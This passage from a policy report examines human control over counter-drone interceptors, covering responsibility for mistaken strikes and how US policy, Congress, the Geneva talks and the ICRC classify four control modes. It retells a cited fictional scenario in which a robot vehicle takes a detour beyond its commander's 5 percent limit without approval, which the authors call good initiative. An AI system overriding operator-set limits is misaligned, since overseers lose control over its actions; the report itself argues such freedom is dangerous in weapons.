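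Boredom is probably less of a problem in Ukraine than it was for the Patriot crews, because many interceptor crews see real targets regularly, but reflexive approval may be a bigger problem. An air force could measure reflexive approval by mixing false targets into simulator sessions and counting how many the operators reject. No maker or military unit discussed so far has published such a test.

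#### Recent errors

Trained pilots in the cockpit still make these mistakes. In early March 2026, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly fire incident. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired on them while responding to Iranian drones, though American officials had not confirmed this. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports that Iranian pilots later claimed their raid had caused the confusion.

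On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after an encounter with another American aircraft, while US forces were responding to Iranian drones and missiles. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Frank reports in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* that the Pentagon calls the cause "incorrect targeting" but has not explained how it happened.

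None of these errors involved an interceptor drone, but they happened in the situation interceptors are built for, when drones arrive among friendly aircraft and there is little time to tell them apart.

### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

The Patriot crews lacked what is usually called *meaningful human control*. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it a theoretical basis. In their account, a person is responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons for and against acting and is the person's own. Supporters therefore want an operator who not only has a button to press but also understands the system well enough, and has enough time, to be fairly held responsible for what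 it does.

There is still no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements that most definitions share:

- operators have enough training and clear information
- they can intervene effectively and have time to do so
- the system is predictable, reliable and well tested
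- a framework of accountability covers its whole life, from design to retirement

Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless want to replace the idea. They argue that close control removes the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on a link that an enemy can cut. Their alternative, *meaningful human command*, borrows from how many Western armies treat junior officers. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to carry out the order. Accountability then rests on the military unit as a whole and its established rules, instead of on one person's ability to intervene.

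Devitt had introduced the term in *Meaningful human command* (2023) with a narrower proposal to use "advance control directives", which set out beforehand what a machine may do in various situations. They are modelled on the advance directives in which patients state which medical treatments to give or withhold.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to report any detour that would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When a fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, the robot's message does not get through, and the robot takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message arrives. Hepworth and colleagues present the robot's decision as good initiative, which it probably is for an ambulance.

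The same freedom would be dangerous in an interceptor. If it lost track of its Shahed and lost its link to the operator, it might attack another aircraft nearby because that seemed to serve the commander's purpose, and approval after the explosion would come too late to prevent the strike. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that mutual trust, a basic principle of this style of command, does not apply to machines. Devitt's directives suit interceptors better because they could forbid the seeker to choose a new target.

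#### Both standards applied to mode 3

MaXon's interceptor meets part of the standard of meaningful human control. The operator has time to choose a track and can cancel the attack while the link works. The system is weaker on information if the operator has no video, and on testing because the published trials involved single targets. The software can also respond to only some of the reasons against an attack. It may reject an aircraft because it does not look like a Shahed, but not because a friendly unit is flying it.

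Video and a second confirmation near the target, as planned for the autonomous LITAVR, would fix much of this. They would help less against a fast jet, which leaves too little time to look.

Meaningful human command is an easier standard to meet. An order to attack one track, in a fixed area and within a few minutes, could qualify if it also specified what the interceptor should do if it lost the target or the link. Tests would then have to show that the interceptor can hit Shaheds and that it obeys those limits when something goes wrong.

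The two standards differ most when the link fails before the seeker has found its target. Strict human control would require the interceptor to break off, because nobody can intervene any more, while human command would let it continue if the commander had accepted that risk. Command is more realistic for the last second or two. Control is safer for choosing a new target, and little is lost if the alternative to striking is to leave one Shahed to the next crew.

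### Who could answer for a mistaken strike

Critics of autonomous weapons fear a "responsibility gap", in which a machine makes a fatal mistake and nobody can fairly be blamed. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always design, approve and deploy the weapon, so a chain of responsibility always exists. But the Tornado case shows that a chain of people can cause a death without any one of them having done enough wrong to be blamed for it. Many people contributed to the shootdown and a human crew fired the missile, yet the American investigation found no negligence.

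The likeliest grounds for blame shift from one mode to the next:

| Control mode | Operator | Commander | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Piloted to impact | Attacked despite a visible reason to stop | Passed on a wrong track or sent an untrained crew | Supplied a faulty link, control or fuse |
| 2. Locked by the operator | Confirmed the wrong object | Allowed confirmation without a readable picture | Built a seeker that changes targets after lock-on |
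| 3. Assigned by the operator | Chose the wrong track or ignored a warning | Allowed use too close to friendly aircraft | Built software that attacks the wrong aircraft on arrival |
| 4. Selected by the machine | Failed to supervise, if supervision was possible | Set a bad rule for what the machine may attack | Built software that misapplies the rule |

The *operator* is the easiest person to blame, as the recommended reprimand in the F/A-18 case suggests. But Dennis White, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam and whose son Nathan was the pilot killed, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible." In mode 3, the operator's part may end minutes before the seeker finds an aircraft. Blaming the operator for the seeker's error would be fair only if the operator had been warned and had time to abort.

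The commander decides where crews may use an interceptor and often which mode they use. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius, an American drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to make the final decision to strike. A commander who removed that step would take on more of the responsibility. Just Security also says it is unclear how far a commander is responsible for attacks on tanks that have left the formation the commander approved.

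Senior leaders can be at fault for ignoring what they already know. Hawley warned about the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper. Between then and the Patriot shootdowns, the Army cut crews' training and experience. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

The case for holding manufacturers responsible grows stronger as software takes over more of the decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that unreliable or opaque behaviour is a design problem rather than an operator problem, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The organisation wants certification before the military awards a contract.

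Buyers could start by asking what data a seeker was trained on. Wood and colleagues cite a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 frames. That is less than ten hours of film. A maker that disclosed the limits of its training data would have a fair defence if an army then used the weapon outside them.

The *state* bears responsibility in every mode, because it bought the weapon, trained the crew and set the rules. It can compensate a family even if no individual was at fault. To establish what went wrong, though, investigators need records of what the operator saw, which object the seeker was following and when the link failed. A successful interception usually destroys the interceptor's memory, so the records have to reach the ground over that link before impact. A jammer on the target is most likely to cut the link in the last few seconds.

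## How weapons law and policy classify the two kinds of control

The law of armed conflict applies the same rules to piloted and self-guiding weapons. It places duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, whether a pilot or software then steers the weapon. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine, Russia and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic rules as customary law.

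An interception counts as an attack because the protocol's definition includes defensive violence against an enemy. A crew shooting down a drone over its own town therefore has the same duties as a crew bombing an enemy bridge.

*Distinction* means attacking only military targets, which clearly include a Geran on its way to a target but not an airliner. The rule protects civilians, so mistakenly shooting down a friendly military aircraft, as Patriot crews did with the Tornado and the F/A-18, is not normally a breach. Orders and national policy provide most of the protection against friendly fire.

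*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the attack's direct military advantage. Over a town, that harm comes mainly from the falling wreck and its warhead. Comparing lives lost with lives saved, as in the earlier calculation of how sure a crew needs to be, is a sensible guide to a decision but not the legal test. Lawyers differ over how far saving one's own civilians counts as a military advantage.

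*Precautions* are the steps that reduce the risk. The people responsible must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose a method that spares civilians where possible, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Hulk's crew takes a precaution when it waits for a Shahed to pass a village. The law takes into account that a crew with a single head-on pass at a jet has fewer feasible options.

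The duty to call off an attack does not outlaw weapons that cannot be recalled, such as artillery shells. But a crew that knows its link may fail must check more before launch. In control mode 3, recognition software does part of the checking, and commanders can rely on it only as far as tests have shown that it works. The protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons, so adding homing to a piloted interceptor may call for a new review.

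### The American directive and its overdue update

The law leaves open how much software may decide, so some governments have written their own policies. One of the most detailed is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds only American forces, but they have trained with Merops, and the directive's categories are also useful for classifying other interceptors.

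President Trump ordered a new version on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to write it and required a review every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

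No updated directive seems to have been made public by early December, so this report uses the January 2023 text. The Pentagon may have changed the rules without publishing them, and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. Congress would probably know of a new directive, though, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update would contain. It calls for AI to be "controllable" and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct the system when necessary. An interceptor that has lost its link would not meet that definition for the rest of its flight, even if it hit the right target.

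### The test is who selects the target

The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it can do both without the operator's input.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, control when the weapon fires, and guide it to the target in the final approach. A specific target group is a particular set of targets, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than all aircraft of a given model. An operator selects targets by sending an interceptor after one group of five Gerans, but not by letting it attack any Geran in the district.

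This test does not depend on whether a pilot or software steers the weapon, so handing the steering over to software does not by itself make the weapon autonomous.

*Mode 1* is mostly outside the directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand and gives laser-guided and wire-guided ones as examples. A piloted interceptor that explodes to destroy its target fits this exclusion well. A reusable fixed-wing interceptor is more like an armed aircraft. The directive covers the autonomous functions of armed, remotely operated aircraft, so there would be little to classify in an interceptor without them. Software that highlights the target, as on the Zerov-8, performs a function that the directive lists as semi-autonomous.

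*Mode 2* is the clearest case because the operator of a LITAVR or Zirka confirms one object, and the directive expressly allows "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets". The classification would be doubtful only if the designers intended the seeker to pick another target after losing the first.

*Mode 4* is autonomous by definition. A system that offers mode 4 as an option also counts as autonomous, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only systems with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously. If American forces bought Airbus's Bird of Prey with its alternative setting, in which it attacks unless the operator objects, they would have to treat the whole system as autonomous, even if crews always used the other setting.

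### Did the operator select a target or only a track?

Mode 3, which MaXon's interceptor uses, is harder to classify, because the operator selects only a symbol on a radar display and software later picks the object to attack. Each classification has some merit.

The case for calling mode 3 semi-autonomous begins with the track, which normally represents one real aircraft. The directive does not require the operator to have seen that aircraft. Its clause on homing munitions that lock on after launch also closely describes mode 3. These munitions count as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in the space it searches (its "acquisition basket") are those the operator selected.

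Under that clause, the answer depends on the airspace as well as the interceptor. For example, a circular basket with a radius of 600 metres covers 1.13 square kilometres. Ignoring differences in height, the chance of finding another aircraft in it is about 1 percent if there is on average one per 100 square kilometres, and 68 percent in a dense attack with one per square kilometre. A real camera looks in only one direction, so it would search a smaller space, but the difference between the two cases would remain.

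The case for calling the interceptor autonomous is strongest in that dense attack. Suppose the software looks for anything shaped like a Shahed and attacks the first one it finds. Under the directive, a type of aircraft does not count as a selected target, so the software is selecting the target within the area the operator chose.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intention, so an error does not by itself determine how an interceptor is classified. If the interceptor hits an aircraft that nobody meant to attack, the directive calls that an "unintended engagement", and the weapon stays in its category. The Patriot missile that followed a false track and hit an F/A-18 would be an example. But if a military knew that its seeker often chose among several aircraft, it could hardly keep claiming that it intended to hit only the selected one.

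MaXon's interceptor therefore counts as semi-autonomous when it pursues a lone Shahed, as in its published trials. Against a dense group, it also counts as semi-autonomous if the operator assigns the whole group as the target and the software cannot attack anything outside that group. It would be autonomous if it could break off and choose a second target by itself.

Just Security has urged the Pentagon to state how tightly bounded a target group must be, which would help in this kind of case. CSIS would go further and treat the software that connects sensors, targets and weapons as a weapon system itself. Reviewers would then examine both the drone and the program that pairs tracks with interceptors, which seems sensible for mode 3.

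| Control mode | Category under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Piloted to impact | Outside it, if the interceptor counts as a manually guided munition | Not required |
| 2. Locked by the operator | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| 3. Assigned by the operator | Semi-autonomous if the search is limited to the selected aircraft or group, otherwise autonomous | Not required if semi-autonomous |
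| 4. Selected by the machine | Autonomous | Required, unless an exemption for supervised defence applies |

### When an autonomous interceptor can skip senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. These officials must check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the design accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

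One exemption in the directive fits interceptor drones well. It covers supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment, not people, in local defence against urgent attacks or attacks by many weapons at once. The weapon must protect an installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. Another exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

A mode 4 interceptor guarding an American air base against Shaheds would probably qualify for the exemption. The interceptor doesn't have to be at the base, because the exemption includes networked defence from elsewhere. A belt of interceptors protecting a whole country is harder to call local defence. It is also unclear whether a city would count as an "installation", because the directive does not define the term.

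The operator must also be able to stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. By the earlier estimate, an operator has to notice a mistake at least 300 metres before impact in a head-on approach to a Shahed. If the software selects its target after that point, the operator is formally able to intervene but doesn't have enough time to do so.

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and they must allow appropriate human judgement. Officials are supposed to document why an exemption applies. A commander who sent a base-defence interceptor to hunt along the front would need new approval.

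The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) wrote that no reviews appeared to have taken place, possibly because no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and deadly enough to need one, or because the Pentagon had waived the review. LawAI lists a provision on these waivers among the notable parts of the 2026 defence act.

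The Pentagon's public description of its policy is stricter than the text. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, subject to review or an exemption. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks, partly for that reason.

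Human Rights Watch also sees the requirement of human judgement weakening. According to its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement. The 2023 directive still contains it, but a memo that pushes for faster adoption may affect how officials apply it, even if the directive's wording stays the same.

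### Lost communications

If communications were lost, the 2012 version of the directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from selecting and attacking targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version does not contain this rule, although the discussion of lost links above attributed it to that version.

Its nearest equivalent is a more general rule that weapons must complete an attack within a time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must end the attack or get further input from the operator. An interceptor without a link cannot get that input, so it must end the attack once it can no longer stay within the limits.

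This supports the middle option in the earlier comparison, in which the interceptor continues only if it has already locked on. An interceptor that loses its link two seconds from a confirmed Shahed can finish the attack. If it also loses the Shahed, it has no selected target left, and an interceptor designed to look for another would no longer be semi-autonomous.

The directive also lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications as possible causes of failure, so designers have to plan for them. It says that reducing the risk of failure to an acceptable level does not mean never attacking, so an interceptor does not have to break off at the first interruption of its signal.

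### What Congress may add

A directive is easier to change than a law, and in 2026 both houses of Congress worked on rules for military autonomy in the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December, but the bill was not yet law. Smith (2026) reported that evening in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House and Senate still seemed to differ on how to pass it, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation.

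Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) deals with standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. These capabilities include interceptors, since kinetic weapons destroy a target by physical force. The provision appeared earlier in a House subcommittee's draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Common standards could make it easier to compare interceptors from different makers, which nobody can do with the published hit rates.

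The Senate committee's draft of June had broader rules, described by Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would have written the directive's review process and its standard of human judgement into law. Weapons would also have needed:

- supervision by a human operator and a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
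- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind the choice of target

A LITAVR operator with live video would have much of this. MaXon's interceptor would have more difficulty meeting the demand for manual control if it sends back no picture. Keeping records would be difficult for any interceptor that destroys itself, unless it transmits them before impact. The draft also included a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would have covered events such as the Delft interceptor chasing a bird or a passing aircraft.

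The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. It covered software that recommends targets or attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines would apply when a mode 3 operator accepts or rejects a suggested target, a step that rules about the interceptor alone would not cover.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of human decisions into law. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts but saw important gaps in the protection of civilians. Liang thought in the summer that the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust rules, in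 *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Negotiators can rewrite or drop any of the June drafts, so the drafts are not a reliable guide to the 4,110-page final bill.

While Congress debated limits, Hegseth was trying to get counter-drone weapons into use faster. In a memo of 28 September, he told the officials who approve requests for these weapons to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version of 5 November required officials to record every delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. It also routed completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

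The memo's concern is reasonable, since the deaths at Tower 22 show that hesitation can be deadly. But it requires officials to justify caution but not haste. A reviewer who doubts that a seeker can tell a Shahed from a light aircraft must now weigh that doubt against the delay that would be recorded.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding treaty by 2026. At the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, states instead agreed to work on an instrument until 2028 and gave no mandate for a binding treaty. They must agree on the instrument by consensus, so a single state can block it.

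Most states favour binding rules, including many in Latin America and Africa, and Austria has been a leading supporter. In late 2025 more than 150 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for progress towards negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. Russia considers existing law sufficient, and the United States has preferred to build on it through non-binding commitments. France and Germany have supported a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that operate outside human control or cannot comply with the law, and regulate the rest.

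China has supported a ban in principle but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started, so even a mode 4 interceptor would fall outside the definition if its operator could abort the attack.

The expert group's working drafts of 2024 and 2025 described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This description covers mode 4 but not modes 1 and 2. Whether it covers mode 3 depends on how "or" is read. If either identifying or selecting is enough, MaXon's interceptor is probably covered, because its software identifies the Shahed on arrival. If the weapon must do both, the operator's choice of track may exclude it. States have also disagreed about whether "lethal" limits the talks to weapons aimed at people. If it does, most interceptors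 are not covered.

### The Red Cross position

In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that matches a general "target profile", so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

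Mode 3 is again the borderline case. The operator knows which track the interceptor is pursuing and roughly when it will arrive, but the final trigger is a match between the camera image and a stored profile of a Shahed. The more other aircraft there are near the track, the more the choice of target depends on the profile, and the closer the interceptor comes to the ICRC's definition.

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. It would allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature. It also wants states to limit how long, how widely and on what scale these weapons operate, use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and ensure that people can supervise them and step in. The ICRC counts existing air defence systems that fire at incoming missiles as autonomous weapons but does not call for a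 ban on them.

An interceptor can meet several of these limits. Its target, a Shahed, is a military object, and its small battery restricts how long and how far it can fly. The limit on civilians is harder to meet. A mode 4 interceptor could meet it over empty fields but not over Kyiv, where the wreckage could fall on people. The American exemption for supervised defence has no comparable condition. It depends on what the weapon protects rather than who might be hurt, so an interceptor over Kyiv could qualify for the exemption and still fail the ICRC's limit on civilians.

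### Ukraine, Britain and the great powers

In Ukraine, the requirement for human approval appears mainly in descriptions of individual systems. The defence ministry says an operator selects the target for MaXon's interceptor and orders the attack, and LITAVR waits for the "Intercept" command. These descriptions show that people still give the order, but not whether a written rule requires this. In 2023, Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step.

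Britain's 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence accepts that people can sometimes exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance instead of approving each shot. Its example is a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences might have to fire faster than anyone could react. On that reasoning, Britain could accept a mode 4 interceptor against a mass attack, as long as people had set tight enough limits. Using one against a lone Shahed would be harder to justify, because an operator would have minutes to decide.

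The United States and China also made a joint commitment in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This principle is so broad that it would allow all four control modes. A pilot who steers the drone to impact is involved in the decision, and so is a commander who authorizes software to attack anything shaped like a Shahed overnight.
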